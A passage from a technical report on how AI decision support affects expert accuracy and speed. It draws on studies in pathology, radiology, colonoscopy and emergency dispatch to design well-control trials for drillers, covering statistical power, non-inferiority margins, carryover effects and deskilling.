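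In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a DNA test. In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. This percentage can make experts look more resistant to wrong advice than they are, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right.

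The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the figure for the physicians who used CORA would be only 2.3%, although they gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted one. A low percentage may therefore mean that the AI seldom contradicted a right answer. Some of the pathologists' changes may also have been unrelated to the AI, since a person who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 26% two weeks later.

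More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. The experts as a whole became more accurate with the AI on this task, so relying on it less wasn't necessarily better.

Decision support can also reduce the accuracy of highly skilled people more than that of others. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of readers who used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and fell by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. An average across all the readers would have hidden this drop.

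Experts often have less to gain as well. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Suppose that right advice raises a novice's accuracy by 15 percentage points and an expert's by 2, and that wrong advice lowers them by 40 and 15. Although wrong advice harms the expert less, the expert benefits overall only if more than 88% of the advice is right, compared with 73% for the novice. At 80%, the novice gains 4 points and the expert loses 1.4. A company could reasonably give the same tool to new drillers and withhold it from the best ones, or let the best ones use it only after reaching their own diagnosis.

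### What makes an error detectable

Experts can notice an error only if they see some sign of it in time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

A driller's best protection against wrong advice is an instrument that doesn't share the software's faults. Suppose half of the software's wrong diagnoses come from a faulty flow meter. A driller who checks the diagnoses against the same meter can catch at most the other half. A flow check collects the returning mud in a separate tank, so it could catch errors in both halves. A second program that reads the same flow meter would help little and might make the driller more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

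The expert also needs enough time to use the evidence. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure did not make pathologists give up right answers more often, but when hurried pathologists did give them up, their final answers were further from the truth. All the pathologists also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried. A driller has time to call the person in charge of the pits during a slow kick, but at ten barrels a minute, the kick may be too large to circulate out safely by the time the driller discovers the error that way.

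Some wrong advice prompts the driller to make a check that reveals the error. If the software displays "influx" when the well is sound, the driller does a flow check and finds that the well isn't flowing. If it displays "mud transfer" when the well is kicking, the driller has a reason to skip the flow check. The rising pit volume is a clue, but the driller may attribute it to the transfer. The more dangerous error is therefore harder to detect, so a simulator test should report the two errors separately.

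An obvious software failure is much safer than wrong advice that looks normal. A driller who sees a blank screen or a negative pit volume can tell that something is wrong with the software. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, by contrast, the wrong diagnosis looked just like the correct ones before it.

### Plausible explanations of a well

Some drilling specialists argue that language models will make errors harder to see. When a conventional model of a well fails, they say, its numbers are wrong, often at the edge of the conditions it was built for, and engineers can estimate how far off it is. A language model has no built-in check on whether its output is physically possible. If it lacks part of the context, it can produce a plausible explanation of the well that breaks the laws of physics, with no sign in the text that anything is wrong.

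Suppose the pits gain ten barrels shortly after a six-barrel mud transfer. A language model that has a record of the transfer but not of its size might write, "The pit gain is consistent with the recorded mud transfer." A busy driller could easily accept that sentence, although four barrels remain unexplained.

This argument is based on how language models fail rather than on a count of drillers they have misled. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely in medicine, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The physicians' results with CORA concern cited passages, so they don't show that fluent prose has this effect either.

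The difference may not be so large. A conventional program with a drifting sensor can display a wrong number that looks normal. People give plausible but wrong explanations too, as the toolpusher on the Deepwater Horizon did with the "bladder effect". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A full sentence can also give a driller more to check than the words "mud transfer". If it gives the size of the transfer as ten barrels, the driller can find out with one call whether that is wrong.

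Researchers could test the argument by giving drillers the same readings and the same wrong diagnosis, written as a two-word label for some and as a fluent paragraph for others. If the specialists are right, the drillers who read the paragraph will reject the diagnosis less often.

The specialists propose putting physical limits on what the software can display. In the example, a simple program could subtract the recorded transfer from the pit gain:

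unexplained volume = 10 − 6 = 4 barrels

If four barrels is more than sensor error could explain, the program would show that figure instead of the reassuring sentence. The check would work equally well for new and experienced drillers, but only if someone had recorded the size of the transfer.

They also want the AI's influence to depend on the engineer's expertise rather than the model's fluency. The radiologists' results partly support this, since the very experienced ones were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But even they accepted or made so many errors that a company couldn't rely on experience alone to catch a wrong diagnosis.

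## What a comparison of speed and accuracy can prove

Many experiments on decision support find a clear saving in time and no significant difference in accuracy. A small experiment can easily miss a large loss of accuracy, so finding no significant difference does not prove that the advice caused no additional errors.

Take a trial in which 20 drillers work without advice and 20 work with it. Each driller decides ten cases, so each arm of the trial produces 200 decisions. Drillers are right 90% of the time without advice and 88% with it. If all the decisions are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is

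standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The 95% interval for the two-point fall in accuracy (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −8 points to +4. It includes zero, so the fall isn't statistically significant. But it also includes a loss of eight points, which would raise the error rate from 10% to 18%.

In practice the interval is wider, because some drillers are better than others and each driller's decisions tend to go the same way. With a correlation of 0.1 between one driller's decisions, a driller who gets one case wrong has a 19% chance of getting another wrong, instead of 10%. With ten cases per driller, this multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

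1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The interval then runs from about −10 to +6 points.

According to Halsey's *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025), around half of research papers wrongly report a non-significant result as no effect. Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that there is no effect, so a high p-value can't show that the assumption is true. One of the alternatives Halsey suggests is to compare how well the data fit two specific possibilities. In the example, even if the decisions are independent, a two-point fall is only 1.3 times as likely if the advice makes no difference as if it causes a five-point fall. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence.

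### Setting an acceptable loss

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers reverse the usual test by starting with the assumption that the advice causes an unacceptable loss, and then checking whether the data rule that out. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin as the loss that is acceptable in return for other benefits, and says that researchers must justify it and fix it when they plan the trial. Otherwise, a team that found a four-point loss could decide afterwards that five points was acceptable.

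With a margin of three points, researchers would read the 95% interval for the change in accuracy as follows.

| Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to +4 | Any loss is within the margin |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Accuracy fell, but by an acceptable amount |
| −8 to +4 | Inconclusive |
| −9 to −4 | The loss is unacceptable |

A trial needs a lot of data to reach the first conclusion. If accuracy is 90% in both arms, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

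n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 2,100

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing software that lowers accuracy by three points to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives software that leaves accuracy unchanged a 90% chance of passing. With ten cases per driller and the same correlation of 0.1, each arm needs about 4,000 decisions, or 400 drillers. If the software lowers accuracy by one point, an acceptable loss, the number of independent decisions needed rises to about 4,900 because the true loss is closer to the margin.

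### Rare failures

Suppose that drillers see 60 wrong diagnoses and reject them all. If they really accepted 5% of wrong diagnoses, a perfect record like this would still occur about once in 22 such trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for such cases. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its true rate is about

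3 / n

For 60 trials, the simple rule gives a limit of 5%. The statistics note *single event* uses a stricter calculation that leaves 2.5% in the tail instead of 5%, which gives a limit of about 6%. Researchers would need 300 wrong diagnoses with no acceptances to lower the simple rule's limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

The 60 trials also have to be independent. Twenty drillers who each see three wrong diagnoses provide less information than 60 drillers who each see one. If every wrong diagnosis concerns the same simulated well, the result may not apply to other wells, however many drillers take part.

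### Who gets the advice, and when

Researchers have to decide whether each expert works under one condition or both, and whether the advice appears at the start or after the expert has answered. The table's first two rows cover who gets the advice, and the last two cover when it appears.

| Design | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | The effect of having the advice | One group may happen to contain better experts |
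| Crossover | The same effect, with fewer experts | Learning, memory and habits carry over |
| Advice after an initial answer | Which answers changed after the advice | Asking for an answer may restore checking |
| Advice from the start | Time and accuracy in normal use | Nobody knows what the expert would have decided alone |

Comparing separate groups requires many people, and researchers often recruit few. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* covers 51 radiology studies. The median number of readers was six, and 69% of the studies used fewer than ten. With six readers, one unusually careful reader can noticeably change the average. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on testing software that marks abnormalities in medical images, recommends confidence intervals that account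 for differences between cases as well as between readers.

In a crossover, each expert serves as their own comparison. For the three-point margin, a crossover with ten cases per driller, five with advice and five without, would need about 380 drillers instead of 800. This assumes that good drillers are equally good under both conditions and that nothing carries over from one condition to the other.

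When participants work both with and without the advice, the first condition often affects how they perform in the second. People improve with practice, so researchers have half the participants start with the advice and half without it, then switch. This balances the effect of practice, but not the effect of a habit that only one order creates. Drillers who start with the software may get used to ignoring the flow meter and then do worse without it. The average score without the software would then be too low, making the software look better than it is.

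*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports a clear example of carryover, though from time pressure rather than advice. In the first of its two experiments, participants solved puzzles in alternating blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they stayed fast without it. The researchers therefore used separate groups for the second experiment. In the trauma study, Mastrianni and colleagues found that the order of conditions had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.87), but its effects on the time to the first and final answers were close to significant (p = 0.06 and 0.07).

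Experts may also remember a case when they see it again. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same images. In the studies covered by *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, the gaps ranged from a few hours to two months. Researchers can avoid the problem by using new cases in the second session, but they then need to randomise which cases each expert sees with advice so that one condition doesn't get the easier ones.

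Some studies have experts answer alone and then show them the AI's advice on the same case. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each X-ray without software and then again with it. Any improvement therefore includes the benefit of a second look. A control group that takes a second look without software would separate that benefit from the effect of the software.

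In a judge-advisor design, participants give an answer before they see the advice, which lets researchers calculate the correction and resistance rates described earlier. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this design to calculate several measures of reliance, and also recorded confidence before and after the advice. But committing to an answer first may lead participants to do checking that they would otherwise skip when using the software.

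*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnoses. The first group reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, and the second group reported 65%. The second group rarely used the advice, changing 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

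For findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who saw the AI's advice first were right more often when it was right (96% versus 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). The differences and the study are both small, so the results could be due to chance. But they fit the pattern described earlier, which *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also reports, that answering first makes people resist good advice as well as bad.

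A trial that asks clinicians for an initial answer before showing them the software's diagnosis tests a different system from a trial that shows the diagnosis immediately. The FDA matches the trial design to the software's intended use. For software meant as a second reader, it gives the example of a reading alone followed by a reading with the software, and for software available throughout, a crossover design.

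### How often the advice should be wrong

A trial has to include wrong advice to show how experts respond to it, but frequent errors make them suspicious of the software. In the life-support experiment, participants who had seen an early failure were much less likely to accept the later wrong diagnosis. If drillers find an error in every fourth diagnosis, they will probably check more than they would on a rig, and the trial will make the software look safer than it is.

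A study that keeps errors as rare as they are in practice needs many cases. If software is wrong once in 100 cases, researchers need 6,000 cases to observe 60 responses to wrong advice. The puzzle experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* used a much higher error rate. The AI gave a wrong answer 20% of the time and a correct but second-best answer another 20%. Its first two answers were always the best ones, because earlier work had found that early mistakes can bias people against an AI.

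A better compromise for drillers would be to show each one a single wrong diagnosis after a run of right ones. Sixty drillers with 12 cases each would provide 60 responses to a first failure in only 720 cases. Researchers would need to weight the results for right and wrong advice by the software's real error rate, because otherwise the average would mostly reflect how many errors they chose to include. The FDA advises against adding cases to a study on the basis of how the software performed on them.

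### Slow, unfinished and wrong decisions

Decision times are usually skewed, because most decisions are fairly quick and a few take a very long time. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the two groups had median times of 139 and 152 seconds per X-ray, but mean times of 189 and 191. The median describes a typical decision, while the mean also reflects the long ones. Both matter on a rig, where a few very slow decisions could cause most of the harm.

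Fogliato and colleagues report that asking for an initial diagnosis did not lengthen the work, but the standard errors of the two mean times were 22 and 36 seconds, so a difference of more than a minute in either direction remains possible. They acknowledge that the times varied so much that a bigger sample is needed. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in pilots' decision times when Hamburg closed (p = 0.66), but with only eight pilots in each group, this is weak evidence that the times were equal.

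Researchers sometimes exclude very long decision times from their analysis. Fogliato and colleagues left out reviews of more than 15 minutes, about 3% of the total, because they assumed the radiologist had taken a break. They report that the choice of cut-off did not affect their findings. Such a cut-off is reasonable for X-rays of dogs, but in a well-control trial it could exclude the drillers who most needed help.

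Leaving out unfinished decisions can reverse a result. Suppose five drillers work without advice. Four close the well after 2, 3, 4 and 5 minutes, and the fifth still hasn't decided when the simulation ends at 15. With advice, five drillers take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 minutes. Counting only finished decisions, the averages are 3.5 minutes without advice and 5 with it, so the advice seems to slow drillers down. If the unfinished decision counts as 15 minutes, the average without advice rises to 5.8 minutes, which is longer than the average with advice.

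Timing only correct decisions creates a similar bias. Suppose 100 drillers each face one kick, which is easy to recognise for half of them and hard for the rest. Easy kicks take two minutes to recognise and hard ones take six, with or without advice. Without advice, drillers get all 50 easy kicks and 40 hard ones right, and the average time for a correct decision is 3.8 minutes. With misleading advice, they still get all the easy kicks right but only ten of the hard ones, and the average falls to 2.7 minutes. The software appears to save more than a minute because fewer of the slow decisions are counted.

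### Speed and accuracy together

Some researchers combine time and accuracy in a single score. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* describes the inverse efficiency score:

score = average time for correct answers / share of answers that are correct

Dividing decision time by the proportion of correct decisions gives a single score, and a lower score is better. Drillers who take 300 seconds and are right 90% of the time score 333. If advice cuts their time to 240 seconds and their accuracy to 80%, they score 300, which looks like an improvement even though they make twice as many errors. The balanced integration score in *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* converts time and accuracy to a common scale and gives them equal weight. Neither score accounts for the harm caused by missing a kick, an unplanned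 flow of fluid into the well.

It is more useful to track each decision over time and report how many experts have decided correctly, incorrectly or not at all. These invented results are for 100 drillers in each arm, all facing a kick.

| | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, after 3 minutes | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Advice, after 3 minutes | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| No advice, after 10 minutes | 90 | 8 | 2 |
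| Advice, after 10 minutes | 86 | 14 | 0 |

If the kick becomes dangerous after three minutes, the advice nearly doubles the number of wells closed in time, but if the crew has ten minutes, drillers do slightly better without it. Separate averages for time and accuracy would not show this difference.

Time and accuracy don't show whether a driller checked the diagnosis or simply accepted it. Researchers also need to record what drillers check and compare it with a list of necessary checks, as in the life-support experiment. They should ask drillers what the readings showed only after the decision, because asking earlier could prompt a check.

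### Comparing the driller, the software and the pair

Researchers can score every decision in a simulator, but in live operations they may never find out whether a decision was right. For example, if a drilling crew responds to a kick warning by pumping heavier mud and no kick follows, researchers may not be able to tell whether the mud prevented the kick or the warning was false.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how researchers can compare decisions with and without AI advice by randomly choosing the cases in which people see it. Suppose a kick-warning program runs in 2,000 similar situations, and the crew sees its output in half of them. These figures are invented and cover the situations in which the crew kept drilling without heavier mud.

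| | Carried on | Kick followed | No kick followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's output hidden | 900 | 30 | 870 |
| Program's output shown | 850 | 10 | 840 |

With the program, 20 fewer kicks followed a decision to carry on. The crew also left 30 fewer safe wells alone. Because the situations were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of safe wells, so about 30 more safe wells must have received heavier mud for no reason. Nobody knows the total number of needless treatments in either half, but the difference between the halves is enough to judge the program:

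change in harm = −20 + 30 × w

where w is the harm of a needless treatment compared with that of a missed kick. The program helps if w is below two-thirds.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a judge in Wisconsin who decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. The judge saw a risk-based recommendation in 948 cases and did not see one in 943 others. Seeing the recommendation reduced how often the judge disagreed with it, from about 30% of cases to 25%, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. It follows from Halsey's argument that the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove the recommendations were useless.

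The method can also compare people with software that decides alone, but it then gives only a range of possible differences, because nobody saw what people would have done after release if the judge set cash bail and the software would have released them. Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations alone tended to do worse than the judge, partly because they would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. In a simulator, researchers can easily make this comparison by running the software on the same cases and scoring it against the known faults. They should do so, because drillers who are more accurate with advice may still do worse than the software alone.

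The method assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect the decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues focused on first arrests to make that assumption more plausible. A driller who has just seen three correct diagnoses may well check less the next time, even if the screen shows no advice. Well-control researchers should therefore randomise drillers or whole shifts instead of individual cases.

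### A trial for well control

Researchers could test a diagnostic program for drillers as follows.

| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 400 working drillers with current well-control certificates, 200 in each arm |
| Cases | 12 per driller in a realistic simulator: six kicks and six harmless events |
| Arms | The same screens and alarms in both, with one arm also seeing a diagnosis from the start |
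| Wrong advice | One case in 12, in which the program calls a kick a "mud transfer" |
| Correctness | Share of kicks shut in before the influx exceeds the well's kick tolerance |
| Time | From the first abnormal reading to the driller's choice, with a limit of 25 minutes |
| Checking | Readings opened, calls made and flow checks done |
| Margin | A loss of five percentage points on kicks |

Separate groups avoid carryover between conditions, and identical alarms ensure that any time saved comes from the diagnosis rather than from earlier notice. The program would give its wrong diagnosis in one of the last four cases. Each of the six kicks would be misdiagnosed for about a sixth of the drillers with the program, so the result wouldn't depend on one well. Drillers without the program would see the cases in the same orders. Everyone with the program would know that it can err, but not how often.

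The clock would stop when the driller decides to shut in the well or resume drilling. Abbas and colleagues distinguish the first control action, the last relevant one and the recovery of the alarm, and this trial should also record the equivalent times. Drillers who do a flow check should have to wait the full 15 minutes if the well isn't flowing, because skipping the wait in the simulator would remove the main reason not to check.

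The program would pass if the 95% intervals ruled out both a loss of more than five points in accuracy on kicks and the possibility that it saves no time. Researchers would also set a limit on needless shut-ins, because the five-point margin applies only to kicks.

The sample size assumes 90% accuracy, a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same driller, and a real program that mislabels one kick in 20. With that sample size, a program that has no effect on accuracy would have a 90% chance of meeting the margin. The trial would also record 200 drillers' responses to a first wrong diagnosis. If wrong advice cut accuracy on those kicks from 90% to 78%, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting the drop. In a third arm, 200 drillers would enter their own diagnosis before seeing the program's. This arm could show whether that step restores checking and how much time it adds.

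The margin depends on what a missed kick costs. On the invented figures used earlier, one odd reading in 500 comes from a kick, and missing it costs 10,000 minutes of rig time. The average cost of a five-point loss is then

1/500 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 1 minute per odd reading

A program that saves more than a minute per odd reading would still save rig time overall. If the true harm is ten times higher, the margin has to shrink to half a point to keep the loss at one minute. The required sample grows with the square of that reduction, so the trial would then need about 20,000 drillers in each arm.

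No simulator trial could recruit that many, but researchers could establish a half-point limit by first testing the program alone on 300 independent recorded kicks. If it mislabelled none, its true error rate on similar kicks would probably be below 1%. If the trial then showed that a wrong diagnosis lowers drillers' accuracy by no more than 50 points, wrong advice would reduce overall accuracy by at most about half a point. This calculation assumes that correct advice doesn't make drillers less accurate, which a trial with 200 drillers in each arm could confirm only to within a few points.

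## Whether results hold with long use and in live operations

A driller in a simulator trial might see a dozen AI diagnoses in a day, whereas one whose rig has installed the software sees them for years, including on night shifts. Nearly all of those diagnoses may be right. Over that time, the driller may learn when to trust the software, stop checking it, or stop reading it. Even a well-run short trial can miss all of these changes.

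### Four effects of the same advice

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects to capture such changes. Each is a difference between two versions of the same decision. Y(before, now) is the average result, where "before" is 1 if the person had advice on every earlier decision and 0 if on none, and "now" is 1 if the person has advice on this decision and 0 if not.

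immediate effect: δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

habituation effect: Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

global effect: τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = δ + Δ

skilling effect: λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The immediate effect is how advice changes the decisions of someone who has never had it before. The habituation effect is how past use of the software changes decisions made with its advice, and the skilling effect is how past use changes decisions made without it. The global effect is the difference between using the software all along and never having it.

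Suppose that drillers make these shares of their decisions correctly after a year.

| | No advice now | Advice now |
|---|---|---|
| No advice before | 80% | 86% |
| Always advice before | 75% | 78% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points, which is what a short trial with new users would have found. The habituation effect is −8, so the global effect is −2, and drillers with the software are right 78% of the time, compared with 80% if the company had never bought it. Switching the software off after a year would lower accuracy further, to 75%, because the skilling effect is −5. A manager who switched it off for a week might conclude that the software raises accuracy by 3 points.

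The habituation effect on decision time can be calculated by the same subtraction. If advice saves one minute at first and three minutes after a year, the effect is a further saving of two minutes. Drillers may have saved those two minutes by learning to read the screen, or by dropping the flow check.

Habituation can also help. If new users lose 3 points but experience adds 7, the company should train drillers in a simulator before they use the software on a well. If an early benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only when it is most likely to help. They note that users may have come to accept all the advice or ignore all of it, and recommend interviews to find out which. A log of drillers' checks would also help, since drillers who ignore the software should work much as they did before.

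The benefit may also change for reasons unrelated to habit. Between the first and twelfth months,

τ₁₂ − τ₁ = (δ₁₂ − δ₁) + Δ₁₂

Suppose the overall effect falls from +6 to −2 points, but drillers who first get the software in month 12 gain only 1 point, perhaps because the company is now drilling wells that are harder to read. The harder wells would then account for five of the eight lost points (the drop from 6 to 1), and habituation for the other three (from 1 to −2).

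### Staggered starts and stops

Nobody can be new to the software and used to it at the same time, so researchers have to compare groups. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to different schedules. Some have the software's advice throughout, some never have it, some start without it and get it at different dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at different dates. In month six of a drilling trial, for example, researchers would compare these groups.

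| Drillers who... | compared with drillers who... | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| get the software this month | have not had it yet | Immediate |
| have had it since month one | get it this month | Habituation |
| have had it since month one | have not had it yet | Global |
| lose it this month | have never had it | Skilling |

A 12-month trial with monthly changes needs 24 groups. Dividing 400 drillers equally would put 16 or 17 in each group, far too few to detect a change of a few points in any one month. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that limit the worst-case error, but they accept that simply comparing "always" with "never" measures the global effect more efficiently and may be better when participants are scarce.

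A year-long comparison is probably the realistic choice for drilling. It would give a buyer the figure that matters most, but wouldn't explain it. The comparison would have to randomise rigs instead of drillers, because drillers on the same rig talk to each other about the software. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend randomising whole sites where people influence one another.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

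Researchers often randomise individual decisions instead, as in the Wisconsin bail trial described earlier. With this design, they can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose half the decisions in the example get advice, and this produces half of each long-term change. Accuracy with advice is 80 + 6 − 4 = 82%, and accuracy without it is 80 − 2.5 = 77.5%. The researchers would report a gain of 4.5 points from software that lowers accuracy by 2 points in full-time use. The estimate is too high because the drillers haven't used the software enough to develop the full habit, and because their unaided decisions, which serve as the comparison, have already got worse.

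Wang and Baiocchi calculate this error for three simple models. In one, people agree with the software more as they use it. In another, each wrong recommendation makes them less willing to follow the next one, and in the third they get better at telling right advice from wrong. None of the models includes skill loss. In a long trial, the error in all three comes to

measured effect − true global effect = −(1 − p) × Δ

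where p is the share of decisions with advice. At p = ½ the trial misses half of the habituation effect, so it flatters software whose benefit fades and undersells software that people learn to use well.

The double wedge removes this error but gives noisier results. In simulations of the first model, it came closer to the true average effect than randomising each decision only with more than about 175 people when their behaviour changed a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it changed a little. A well-control trial might recruit a few hundred people, so randomising each decision would often estimate the overall effect better, but it could not separate the four effects without further assumptions.

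According to Wang and Baiocchi, researchers who had earlier analyzed the Wisconsin trial found no carryover between the judge's cases but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

The framework also assumes that the software stays the same during the trial. If a vendor updates a diagnostic program every few months, drillers have to get used to a slightly different program each time, and a year's results may describe a version no longer in use.

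### Skill without the software

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 procedures they did without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

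The study can't establish that the software caused the fall of six points in three months, though such an effect would be alarming. It compared the doctors with their own earlier performance rather than with similar doctors who had never used the software, so it doesn't measure the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it. The two sets of patients may have differed, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for recorded differences, but the adjustment can't correct for unrecorded ones.

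A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

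| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change among the inexperienced doctors once they allowed for differences between doctors. The group's detection rate in the last phase suggests that they kept part of their gain, but it is misleading because the three of the seven doctors with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. If every doctor had returned to their original rate, the group's rate would still have been about 35.8%.

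For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, without a control group. The experienced ones found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

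Drillers could be more vulnerable to losing skill than colonoscopists, because a colonoscopist who works without software gets practice with every patient, whereas a driller may go years without a real kick. Companies could check for lost skill when drillers renew their well-control certificates, by testing everyone in a simulator without the software and comparing those who use it at work with those who don't. To measure the software's effect on skill properly, companies would need to have chosen at random which rigs got it.

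### From players to working drillers

Results from an experiment can also fail to carry over to live operations because the participants, setting or measured outcome differ too much from the real ones. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the people and the task can matter. Over 400 people recruited online played a game in which they clicked on squares of a map to look for oil. Each click revealed how much oil lay there, and some squares carried an environmental cost. Most players had software that suggested where to drill, with high, medium or low accuracy. For some of these players, the software ignored the environmental cost, and the researchers told them so.

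The players tended to score better with the software. They followed it more closely when it was more accurate and showed no sign of automation bias. Their survey answers reflected its accuracy less well than their clicks did, which is another reason to distrust user ratings.

But each player had 75 clicks and learned the result of each one immediately. A driller who sees 20 "mud transfer" messages a year, one in 1,000 of them wrong, will on average see a wrong one every 50 years, and so can't learn the software's accuracy from experience as the players could. Solans and colleagues also designed the game to study people without expertise and say that it doesn't simulate high stakes, so drilling companies can learn very little about kicks from the result.

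Even working drillers may behave differently in a simulator than on a rig. Lobdell and Khatun's *Eye-tracking study shows trends in drillers' task engagement and loads* compares IOGP's simulator sessions with recordings from a live onshore rig. Drillers spent less time looking at automated drilling in the simulator, but still watched it closely on the rig. Simulator tests could therefore exaggerate how readily drillers stop monitoring automated equipment.

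Simulators could also make drillers look more attentive than they are. Unlike the drillers in the simulator, all the drillers on the live rig spent considerable time looking at things unrelated to the job, such as food, cups and wall posters. Some stared at one spot for 20 to 30 seconds. Every stare longer than ten seconds came in the second half of a 12-hour shift, which may point to fatigue or boredom. When the work got busy, conversation drew the drillers' attention away from their screens.

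The simulator figures come from only four drillers, three in 2022 and one in 2023, and Lobdell and Khatun say the research was too limited for detailed statistical conclusions about time on shift. The differences can still help researchers design a test. A driller who arrives fresh, expects a kick and has nobody to talk to will probably notice a pit gain sooner than the same driller ten hours into a shift. Researchers could place some cases late in a long simulated shift and have a colleague interrupt. They should also copy a real rig's alarms, since the alerts on the rig IOGP studied had no flashing lights or sound.

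### Alerts for cardiac arrest

The most informative test in live operations was a randomised trial in a Copenhagen emergency call centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). When somebody's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says and then explain how to do chest compressions. The trial tested alerts from software that analysed the calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second.

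Judged by itself, the software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. These figures cover all 169,049 calls that it processed.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly classified | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

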